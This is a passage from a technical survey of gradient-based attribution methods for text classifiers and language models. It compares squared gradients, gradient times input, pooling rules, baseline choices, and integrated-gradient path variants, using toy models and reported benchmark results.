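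*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that gradients may be close to zero for a well-fitted function. A word that the network used can therefore score near zero when the input contains more evidence than the prediction requires, as in "good good film".

Gholizadeh and Zhou raise the related objection that a derivative estimated by changing an input by a step h can depend heavily on h. They suggest that a larger step may be more stable. Backpropagation avoids this numerical problem because it uses no step. A larger step can still be informative, though, because it measures the effect of a replacement rather than a slope. In Model B, a small shift in the vector for "good" has no effect, but setting the vector to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

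### Early uses on text

Two earlier papers applied derivatives to text, though neither used exactly the squared gradient. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) looked for the sentences that best summarise a film review. They followed the reasoning behind Simonyan's saliency maps, but differentiated an error instead of a class score. To compute this error, they reversed the network's prediction and treated the reversed label as correct.

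They also took the derivative with respect to the 1 in the word's one-hot vector, rather than stopping at the embedding, so the word's score is the absolute value of the dot product between its embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* lists their method under gradient magnitude, while *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* credits them with gradient times input. Their formula is closer to gradient times input, apart from the absolute value.

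To test the method, they scored whole sentences in the same way and gave the highest-scoring ones to a separate classifier. It labelled 83.0% of reviews correctly from the full text, 82.8% from the highest-scoring sentences (at most a fifth of the total), and 73.2% from randomly chosen sentences. The result supports the sentence scores but does not test the scores for single words.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) stayed closer to the image version and took the absolute value of each derivative. They drew these values as a heat map, with one row per word and one column for each of the 60 embedding dimensions, instead of pooling them into word scores. For "I hate the movie", all three of their recurrent networks had large derivatives at "hate".

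The simplest network correctly rated a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", very negative, but its heat map highlighted only the second clause. The network confidently rated that clause positive when given it alone, so the first clause must have mattered to the prediction even though its derivatives were small. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases. Saturation would produce this pattern, but they did not test for it.

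### Estimating the effect of a word swap

The gradient is more useful before squaring, because it can then predict the effect of a particular replacement. If a word's embedding changes from e to e′, the first-order estimate of the change in f is

(e′ − e)·∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient at that word's position in the original text. Replacing "film" with "dull" in Model A shifts the vector by (−1.2, 0.6). The dot product with (2, −1) is −3, which is exactly how much the output falls.

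*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes how HotFlip, which finds changes that fool a text classifier, uses this estimate to predict a swap's effect on the model's error. Testing every replacement in a 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 would take about 600,000 forward passes. The estimate needs one backward pass, plus a dot product for each candidate. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for explaining text models, includes HotFlip and says it answers "a sensitivity question" about how the prediction would change if certain words were different.

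*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the same estimate to reward models, which rate a large language model's answers during training. Each token's score, (e − e_∅)·∇R, estimates how much the token adds to the rating R compared with an empty token, where e and e_∅ are the embeddings of the token and the empty token. One backward pass scores all N tokens, while replacing each token with the empty one in turn would take N forward passes.

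The estimate is exact if f is linear along the straight line from e to e′, and good if the gradient changes little along that line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the error for a step δ as ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If f is smooth enough, the remainder grows at most with the cube of the step's length. For small steps, halving δ halves the estimate but divides the main error term by four.

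Gradient estimates can be wrong for larger steps, as in Model B. Replacing "good" with "dull" in "good film" lowers the output from 1 to −3, but the gradient at "good film" is zero, so the estimated change is 0. The reverse swap raises the output by 4, but the estimate from the gradient at "dull film" is a rise of 6.5. *AtP* (2024) reports the same weakness in the attention mechanism of language models, where a linear approximation is particularly poor if either end of the step lies in a saturated region.

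Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching, which applies the same formula to a model's internal activations instead of its word embeddings, in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. When they swapped a name or another token in the prompt, the average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. These figures do not apply directly to embeddings, but there is reason to expect the formula to be inaccurate there too. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that the approximation worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer adds to. At the first layer, this vector is essentially the word's embedding.

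*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes part of the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales each internal vector to a standard length. Lengthening or shortening the vector then has almost no effect on the output, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero, even though replacing the vector may change the output a lot.

A real word swap is also a large step. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a small language model, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one dimension. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's analysis covers shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, so a typical swap with even the nearest token is 50 to 100 times larger. *SemRoDe* (2024) notes that the shift differs for every pair of words,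 which makes it hard to choose one step size in advance. The estimate can still be good over a large step, however, if the model is nearly linear along it.

Replacing words with similar ones is another way to measure sensitivity, and it needs no derivatives. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, point out that the smallest possible change to a token is a swap with its nearest neighbour. They replace each token with several close neighbours, sample many answers to the original and altered prompts, and compare the two sets. This works for models whose gradients are not available, but it requires repeated sampling for every token in the prompt.

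## From one score per embedding dimension to one score per word

Researchers use at least six rules to combine a word's derivatives into a single score, one of which is to square them and add the squares. They can apply the same rules to gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, which also produce one number per dimension. In some tests, the choice of rule has changed the results more than the choice between gradient methods.

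### Six pooling rules

Let u_d be the score of a word's d-th embedding dimension. For a sensitivity score, u_d is the derivative g_d = ∂f/∂x_d. For gradient times input, it is the product x_d g_d.

| Rule | Score of the word | Sign | Total over all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Σ_d u_d | Kept | Sum of all T × D scores |
| Mean | (1/D) Σ_d u_d | Kept | The same sum divided by D |
| L1 norm | Σ_d abs(u_d) | Lost | Sum of all absolute scores |
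| L2 norm | √(Σ_d u_d²) | Lost | No simple meaning |
| Squared L2 norm | Σ_d u_d² | Lost | Sum of all squared scores |
| Largest absolute value | max_d abs(u_d) | Lost | No simple meaning |

The plain sum and the mean always rank the words of a text in the same order, because the mean divides every word's sum by the same D. The L2 norm and its square also always agree with each other. Other pairs of rules can disagree. If one word has derivatives (3, 2) and another has (4, 0), the first ranks higher under the L1 norm (5 versus 4) but lower under the L2 norm (about 3.6 versus 4).

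The L2 norm of a word's gradient and the squared L2 norm rank words identically, but they can give different results when used as weights. In their newsgroup study, Arras and colleagues multiplied each word vector in a post by the word's score, added up the vectors, and plotted the resulting document vectors. The squared norm separated the topics about as well as LRP did, while the plain norm gave dense, partly overlapping clusters. If one word's gradient is three times as long as another's, squaring gives it nine times the weight instead of three.

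Summing a word's scores across embedding dimensions makes sense only if the total is meaningful. LRP scores are shares of the output, so the same study summed them, but it used the squared L2 norm for sensitivity. Arras and colleagues later also summed the products in gradient times input, which gives the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested both the L2 norm and the dot product. For images, Simonyan's saliency maps used the largest absolute value across a pixel's colour channels.

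Others apply a norm even where a sum would be meaningful. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, used the L2 norm for both the gradient and gradient times input, and an "absolute sum" for LRP, so their scores do not separate praise from criticism. On film reviews, the five words with the highest average scores included "mess" and "fine" under gradient times input, and "lacks" and "hilarious" under LRP. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L1 norm for gradients and integrated gradients, and the L2 norm for gradient times input. It bases the L2 choice on a comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020).

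Taking the L2 norm of a word's gradient times input products, instead of their sum, loses the sign of the word's contribution. In Model A, where the gradient is (2, −1), the products for "film" are 0.4 and −0.4. Their sum is 0, which is correct because "film" adds nothing to the output, but their L2 norm is 0.57. For "good film dull", the sums are 3.5, 0 and −3, which add up to the output of 0.5. The L2 norms are 3.04, 0.57 and 2.24, which add up to 5.84, and a reader can't tell from them that "dull" lowered the score.

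Papers do not always state their rule for combining dimension scores. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, complain that readers often have to check the code to learn whether scores are signed. Some rules are also misnamed. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists an "L2 norm" whose formula is the sum of squares, without the square root. In *Quantus + NLP*, a tutorial that its author describes as not yet working, Sereda computes integrated gradients without multiplying by the embedding. The code then pools the averaged derivatives with the trapezoid rule and takes the absolute value. Because the trapezoid rule gives the first and last embedding dimensions half the weight of the others, a word's score can depend on the order in which the model stores its dimensions.

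### Changing the coordinates

Suppose the first layer of a network computes We from each embedding e. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible D × D matrix A and replace W with WA⁻¹, the layer computes (WA⁻¹)(Ae) = We as before, so the network gives the same output for every text.

The gradient, however, changes. As a function of the new embedding e′ = Ae, the target score is f(A⁻¹e′), and by the chain rule its gradient is

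g′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀg,

the inverse transpose of A times the old gradient g. The dot product of the new embedding and the new gradient is

(Ae)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = eᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g = eᵀg.

Summing gradient times input over the embedding dimensions therefore gives the same score for every A. The squared L2 norm of the gradient becomes gᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹g, which equals gᵀg for every gradient g only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, meaning that A is a rotation or a reflection.

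Rescaling one embedding coordinate can reverse the ranking of two words by squared gradient norm. Suppose the words have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2), with squared norms of 9 and 4. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by three and divide the weights applied to it by three, the model still computes exactly the same function of the text. But a given step along that coordinate has a third of its former effect, so the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 2), with squared norms of 1 and 4, and the second word now ranks first.

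The other rules for pooling raw derivatives can fail even under a rotation. For example, rotating all embeddings by 45 degrees anticlockwise turns the gradients (5, 0) and (4, 4) into about (3.54, 3.54) and (0, 5.66).

| Rule | (5, 0) before | (4, 4) before | (5, 0) after | (4, 4) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 8 | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| L1 norm | 5 | 8 | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| Largest absolute value | 5 | 4 | 3.54 | 5.66 |
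| L2 norm | 5 | 5.66 | 5 | 5.66 |

Every ranking reverses except the one by L2 norm. This gives a precise reason for Gholizadeh and Zhou's view that simply adding up a gradient's components "does not make much sense". It also counts against taking the L2 norm of the products in gradient times input. If we rotate Model A so that its gradient lies along the first axis, both products for "film" become 0, so the word's L2 score falls from 0.57 to 0. The plain sum of the products is 0 before and after the rotation.

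Poerner and colleagues point out that the dot product e·g is also a derivative, taken with respect to the 1 in the word's one-hot vector. Because this derivative is for a word rather than an embedding dimension, it does not depend on the coordinate system used for the embedding. Madsen and colleagues define all their gradient scores at this one-hot layer. The derivative for each word v in the vocabulary is then e_v·g, and the choice of A affects neither these derivatives nor any norm of them.

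The norm of the one-hot derivatives depends on the vocabulary. In Model A, these derivatives are 3.5, 0 and −3 at every position, so their squared norm is 21.25. Adding a fourth dictionary word with w·e = 5 would raise the squared norm to 46.25 for every word in every text, even in texts that do not contain the new word.

Despite the coordinate argument, gradient norms may still rank words well in a particular trained model. Training usually starts with all embedding dimensions on the same scale, so extreme stretches like the one above may be rare. Even a score that is the same in all coordinates can be a poor guide to what the model used, so its accuracy has to be tested.

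### Pieces of words and the input layer

When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, we can score the whole word by adding or averaging the scores of its tokens. The same choice arises for sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) takes the L1 norm of each token's gradient and adds the norms within each source, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over each sentence. Suppose one sentence has ten tokens that score 1 each and another has two that score 3 each. Adding gives the first sentence 10 and the second 6, while averaging gives them 1 and 3, which reverses their order. Adding preserves the total, but it favours long sentences and words that the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

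Adding up the scores of a word's pieces also suits some norms better than others. If a word's two pieces have gradients with L2 norms of 3 and 4, the norms add up to 7, but the gradient of both pieces taken together has an L2 norm of 5. The squared L2 norms, 9 and 16, do add up to the squared norm of the combined gradient, 25. L1 norms also add up to the L1 norm of the combined gradient.

To compare models with different tokenizers, *ABLE* converts token scores into word scores. It computes each token's score as the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, divides that score evenly among the token's characters, and then adds up the character scores in each word. A space's score goes to the word before it. For example, if a token consists of a space and "dull" and has a score of −5, the preceding word receives −1 and "dull" receives the other −4, so the total stays the same.

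Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compare word scores between an English sentence and its German translation. For example, they add the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compare the sum with the score of "8pm".

It also matters which vector counts as the input. BERT, a widely used language model, adds three vectors for each token: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The gradient with respect to the sum z = e + p + s is the same as the gradient with respect to e alone, because shifting e by some amount shifts z by the same amount. Scores that use only the gradient therefore do not change. Gradient times input does change, from g·e to

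g·z = g·e + g·p + g·s.

Suppose a version of Model A adds the position vector (0.5, 0) to the second word's vector before applying its weights. In "good film", the score of "film" is 0 if we use the word vector alone and 1 if we use the sum. The score from the word vector alone measures what the word contributed. The extra 1 is part of the output, but it would be there for any word in second place.

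BERT then rescales the sum with layer normalisation. Derivatives with respect to the normalised vector differ from those with respect to the sum, so even the gradient norms change.

### Measured effects of pooling

Atanasova and colleagues compared the mean with the L2 norm for three gradient methods, three types of network and three datasets. They combined several measures of quality, such as agreement with human highlighting, into one figure between 0 and 1. The L2 norm did better in 26 of the 27 comparisons. For gradient times input on BERT, the L2 norm scored 0.80, 0.68 and 0.75 on the three datasets, and the mean scored 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31. For the plain gradient, their scores never differed by more than 0.09.

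They suggested that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Results from Zaman and Belinkov suggest that the cause is instead the loss of sign. Using two multilingual models, Zaman and Belinkov measured how well the scores of an English sentence correlate with those of its translations. Their methods included the plain gradient, in an implementation that takes absolute values before any pooling, and guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient only at ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero). BERT-type models use a different function, so both methods should start from the same gradient, and their results with the L2 norm are indeed identical, at 0.566. With the mean, the plain gradient scores 0.568 and guided backpropagation 0.003. Both average the same number of values, but only guided backpropagation lets positive and negative derivatives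 cancel.

Gradient times input scored 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm, the best result in the comparison. The mean ranks words exactly as the dot product does, so the 0.06 applies to gradient times input in its usual form. Taking the L2 norm of the products is in effect a different method, whose scores have no sign and no meaningful total.

The test may also favour unsigned scores for reasons unrelated to the prediction. The L2 norm of a layer's activations, which does not depend on the output being explained, reached 0.70. When Zaman and Belinkov instead deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the predicted probability, the two rules performed similarly for gradient times input. The L2 norm rule did better when they explained the top class score (0.315 to 0.295) and worse when they explained the model's error (0.298 to 0.307).

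*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* has a clearer standard of correctness, because its models were trained to rely on special tokens planted in the text. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient placed 87% to 100% of these tokens at the top of the ranking, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut. The signed mean placed 34% to 46% there. The two norms gave practically the same results.

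The pattern was less regular for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. When a single planted token decided whether a comment counted as toxic, the mean found it 59% of the time, the L2 norm 37% and the L1 norm 29%. But the mean did worse than the norms when it missed. On average, one had to go six words down the mean's ranking to reach the token, compared with two words down the norms' rankings.

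*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* attributes one study's poor results to the pooling rule. It reports that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean in 2021, citing Atanasova's comparison, even though the mean had done badly there. They found single planted tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

Madsen and colleagues tested signed and unsigned scores on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained to cope with masked words. They masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measured how much further performance fell than under random masking. Higher figures are better, and a negative figure is worse than chance. On film-review sentences, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost equal, at 12.1 and 12.2. Dropping the sign raised gradient times input from −3.7 to 7.1 but lowered integrated gradients from 31.8 to 13.7. On a set of reasoning questions, it raised gradient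 times input from 19.7 to 27.3 and lowered integrated gradients from 40.3 to 29.1. Dropping the sign helped gradient times input because its signs were unreliable, but it removed useful information from integrated gradients, so the L2 norm is a poor choice as the default for all gradient methods.

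## Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both give each word a signed score. Gradient times input multiplies the word's embedding by the gradient at the input text. Integrated gradients multiplies the difference between the embedding and a baseline vector by the average gradient along a path from the baseline to the text.

### Gradient times input

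People who debug linear models often multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the counterpart of these coefficients in a deep network, which makes its product with the input a reasonable starting point for attribution. The score of the t-th word is

R_t = x_t · ∇_{x_t} f = Σ_d x_{t,d} ∂f/∂x_{t,d}.

The gradient-times-input score R_t is a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output would fall if the word's vector were replaced with zeros. A word gets a non-zero score only if it is present with a non-zero vector and the network's output changes when the input moves along that vector.

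In Model A, the words in "good film dull" again score 3.5, 0 and −3. "Film" scores 0 because its vector is at right angles to the gradient.

These scores add up to the output of 0.5 only because Model A is linear and returns 0 when all the vectors are zero. If we square its output, "Good film dull" has an output of 0.25, and the gradient at each word is 2 × 0.5 × w = w, as before. The scores are still 3.5, 0 and −3, so their total of 0.5 is twice the new output.

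Saturation is a bigger problem. In Model B, "good good film" is above the cap of 1, so all three words score 0, just as they do with the squared gradient.

*ABLE* still uses gradient times input by default because the method needs only one backward pass and its simple form makes it possible to analyse how stable the scores are.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. A point on this line is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. The score of the i-th table entry is

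IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

A word's score is the sum of the attributions for its D embedding entries, which equals the dot product of x_t − x′_t with the average gradient at that word's position. All the words move from the baseline to their real vectors at the same time.

The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). To prove this, let φ(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). Then:

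1. By the chain rule, φ′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.
2. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0) = Σ_i IG_i(x), and the left side is f(x) − f(x′).

The proof requires f to be continuous and to have well-behaved derivatives almost everywhere. Networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet this condition.

With zero vectors as the baseline, the sum of w·e over the words of "good good film" in Model B is 7α along the path, so it reaches the cap at α = 1/7. The gradient is w before that point and zero after it, so the average gradient is w/7. Each "good" scores 3.5/7 = 0.5 and "film" scores 0. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

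Adding "dull" lowers the sum to 4 but leaves the output at 1. The average gradient becomes w/4, so the scores are 0.875 for each "good", 0 for "film" and −0.75 for "dull". "Dull" gets a negative score even though removing it would not change the output.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with a set of axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score |
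| Sensitivity(b), also called Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on scores 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function give the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times the scores for f₂ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal |

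Sensitivity(a) is usually just called "Sensitivity". Like the squared gradient, gradient times input violates it where the output is flat. In the one-variable version of Model B, moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1.

Two theorems support choosing integrated gradients. A path method integrates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman, who was studying how to divide the cost of a shared project, proved that only path methods always satisfy Sensitivity(b), linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and his co-authors then proved that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry.

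These results do not rule out all other methods. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that Friedman considered only monotone paths, on which no feature's value reverses direction. Averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms and can produce different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

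Any one axiom alone rules out even fewer methods. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), implementation invariance also holds for SHAP and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. None of the axioms specifies which baseline to use.

### Computing the integral

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

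IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i.

With a single step and a zero baseline, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. It needs more steps when the gradient changes along the path. For "good good film" in Model B, if we use five steps, they all land on the flat part and every word scores 0. With 20 steps, two land on the slope and the word scores add up to 0.7. With 50 steps, seven land on the slope and the scores add up to 0.98.

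Under completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so comparing their sum with this value checks the error. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of this value, and they recommend adding steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, although many steps can run in parallel.

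Attributions can sum to nearly the right total without explaining the prediction well. Sanyal and Ren computed integrated gradients for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 300 cut the completeness error from 8.1% to 0.7%. But when they replaced the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding, the change in the log-probability of the predicted class stayed between −0.98 and −0.93, so the extra steps barely affected how well the scores identified important words.

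### Choosing a baseline

For text, the baseline is a table of vectors, usually with the same neutral vector in every row. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) defines four baseline options for RoBERTa.

| Baseline | Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Unimportant words have short vectors | It matches no token the network has seen |
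| Padding token | An empty position carries no information | Its vector may lie close to a real word |
| Mask token | The network reads a mask as a missing word | Many language models have no mask token |
| Average embedding | An average word is neutral | The average matches no word and depends on the vocabulary |

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score. Suppose the padding vector in Model A is (−0.5, 0.5), for which w·e is −1.5. Measured from this baseline, "good", "film" and "dull" score 5, 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 3.5, 0 and −3. "Film" now counts as positive evidence because it is more positive than padding. If we use the average of the three embeddings as the baseline, "film" scores about −0.17 because it is slightly less positive than the average word. All three sets of scores satisfy completeness, but each measures the change in output from a different baseline.

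Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, because an input can have a zero output and still contain plenty of information. For example, an attacker can alter a picture slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero.

The zero vector may not always work as the integrated-gradients baseline for text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) finds no clear pattern in the integrated-gradient scores for a question-answering example and suggests that the zero baseline was the cause.

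Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. BERT-type models learn to fill in masked words, so the mask vector should be roughly equally close to every word, while an untrained padding vector could happen to be near a particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but they suspect that padding is a poor baseline because training does change its vector. They compared the model's output for texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, but with a single token the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40.

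Researchers often leave some tokens unchanged in the baseline. The 2025 study of RoBERTa keeps the start and end markers, which then score 0 because x_t − x′_t is zero. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that reads text and images. It keeps the prompt template, replaces the user's words with padding and uses a black picture as the image baseline. The method attributes only the difference between the baseline and the input, so the model may still use an unchanged token that scores 0.

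### Paths closer to real words

In a saturated network, integrated gradients avoids the flat region near the text only by relying on points between real words, where the network was not trained. In Model B, all the credit for "good good film" comes from the first seventh of the straight path, where the vector for "good" is less than a seventh of its usual length and matches no word.

Sanyal and Ren proposed discretized integrated gradients, which bends the path towards real words. Starting at the word's own vector, the algorithm works back towards the baseline:

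1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest change to lie between the word and the baseline in every dimension. The "max-count" version picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in between.
3. Adjust each remaining dimension of the anchor so that it also lies in between. The result is a point on the path.
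4. Continue the search from the anchor until the path has m points.

The score then adds up, over these points, the gradient in each dimension times the distance to the next point in that dimension.

The third step can move an anchor well away from its original word vector. If the path runs from "good" at (1.5, −0.5) to the zero vector with "film" at (0.2, 0.4) as the anchor, the anchor's first coordinate lies between those of the endpoints, but its second does not. With m = 10, the algorithm changes the second coordinate from 0.4 to −0.45, so the path goes through (0.2, −0.45) instead of the vector for "film".

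Even so, the paths came closer to real words. On film-review sentences with DistilBERT, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring 20% of words, rose from 0.248 to 0.310. Sanyal and Ren report that their method did better than other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

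Closeness to real words may not explain the improvement. On long film reviews, the change in log-probability was −0.834 with anchors chosen at random from the entire vocabulary, −0.446 with ordinary integrated gradients, and −0.878 with the best version of the method. Random anchors therefore achieved about 90% of the gain. Distance to real words also poorly predicted the results for BERT and RoBERTa.

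#### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard raised a different objection. When every word moves at once, the words on the path can combine into a sentence with a different meaning, even if each point is close to a real word. Sequential integrated gradients handles each word separately:

1. Replace only the i-th word with the mask token and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
2. Integrate the gradient along the straight line from the mask vector to the word's vector.
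3. Add up the word's D scores.
4. Repeat for every word, then divide all the scores by their overall norm.

Completeness now holds separately for each word, so before the final division, a word's score equals f(x) minus the output with that word masked. This is an occlusion score, which one extra forward pass per word could compute exactly. The integration splits the score among embedding dimensions, but the third step adds the parts back together, so the path has no effect on the word scores apart from numerical error.

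The scores no longer divide up the output for the whole text. If the mask in Model B is the zero vector, removing either "good" from "good good film" leaves the output at 1, so every word scores 0, while ordinary integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

Enguehard compared these methods using both padding and mask baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness on film-review sentences, where higher is better.

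| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The discretized method beat ordinary integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was padding, but lost in all nine when the baseline was the mask. Its original advantage therefore depended on a weak baseline, and changing the baseline improved ordinary integrated gradients more than using a nonlinear path did.

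The sequential method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations with the mask baseline, and its results depended less on the baseline. But the test removes words, which gives an advantage to a method whose scores measure the effect of masking single words. The sequential method is slow when computed by integration. On 2,000 long reviews, it took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa on one graphics processor.

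#### Evenly spaced points

Sinha Roy and Kundu noticed that the discretized path can go far from both the word and the baseline. Their method, uniform discretized integrated gradients, keeps the path close to the straight line between the two. It places evenly spaced points on that line, finds a word near each point, and adjusts that word's embedding as Sanyal and Ren do.

On film-review sentences with DistilBERT, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the discretized method and 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. Their method uses a mask baseline, but their figures for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Enguehard reports 0.445 for ordinary integrated gradients with a mask baseline, which is higher than all three, so much of the reported gain may come from the choice of baseline. The new method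 takes six times as long as ordinary integrated gradients for the same number of steps, although it still performed best when all methods had the same computing time.

#### What a bent path gives up

Any path other than the straight line violates symmetry for some functions. The discretized paths also depend on the vocabulary and on the coordinates of the embedding space, because each point on the path must lie between the endpoints in every dimension separately.

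Completeness is also harder to achieve numerically. Adding steps to a discretized path changes its route, and in Sanyal and Ren's test, the error grew from 2.3% with 10 steps to 11.0% with 300. To reduce the error, they keep the route and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. With 30 steps, three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, though the change in log-probability got slightly worse. On the same dataset and type of model, Sinha Roy and Kundu found a much larger median error of 33% for the discretized method, and 25% for their own method.

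Enguehard replied that a path does not have to be monotone for the integral to exist. A path could then go through the exact vectors of real words. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes that completeness does not guarantee Sensitivity(a) on such paths. For example, take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 1) and an input of (1, 1). If the path goes through (0, 0) and then (1, 0), the output rises only on the last stretch, where x₂ returns to 1. x₂ therefore gets the entire score and x₁ gets 0, although the baseline and input differ only in x₁.

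Enguehard also writes that the sequential method can violate symmetry, and it can for single entries of different words. For the function x₁,₁x₁,₂x₂,₁, with every entry equal to 1 and a zero baseline, x₁,₁ scores 0.5 and x₂,₁ scores 1. Enguehard's own example, a symmetric function of two identical words, does not violate symmetry. The two words get equal scores because swapping them turns one masked text into the other.

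### Variants for large language models

Most large language models are autoregressive, predicting each token from the ones before it, and have no mask token. Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline for these models, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that an autoregressive model never learns to treat either as missing information. Its own model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so it uses the mask as its baseline. The model therefore sees both ends of the path, the mask and the word, during training, but not the mixtures in between.

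The evidence on integrated gradients in large models is mixed. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to find tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Liu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion when they compared one of their gradient scores with a version integrated from a zero baseline. They found that the part of the path far from real inputs distorted the results. However, they took the L2 norm of each token's integrated vector instead of the usual signed sum, so their scores did not have the completeness property.

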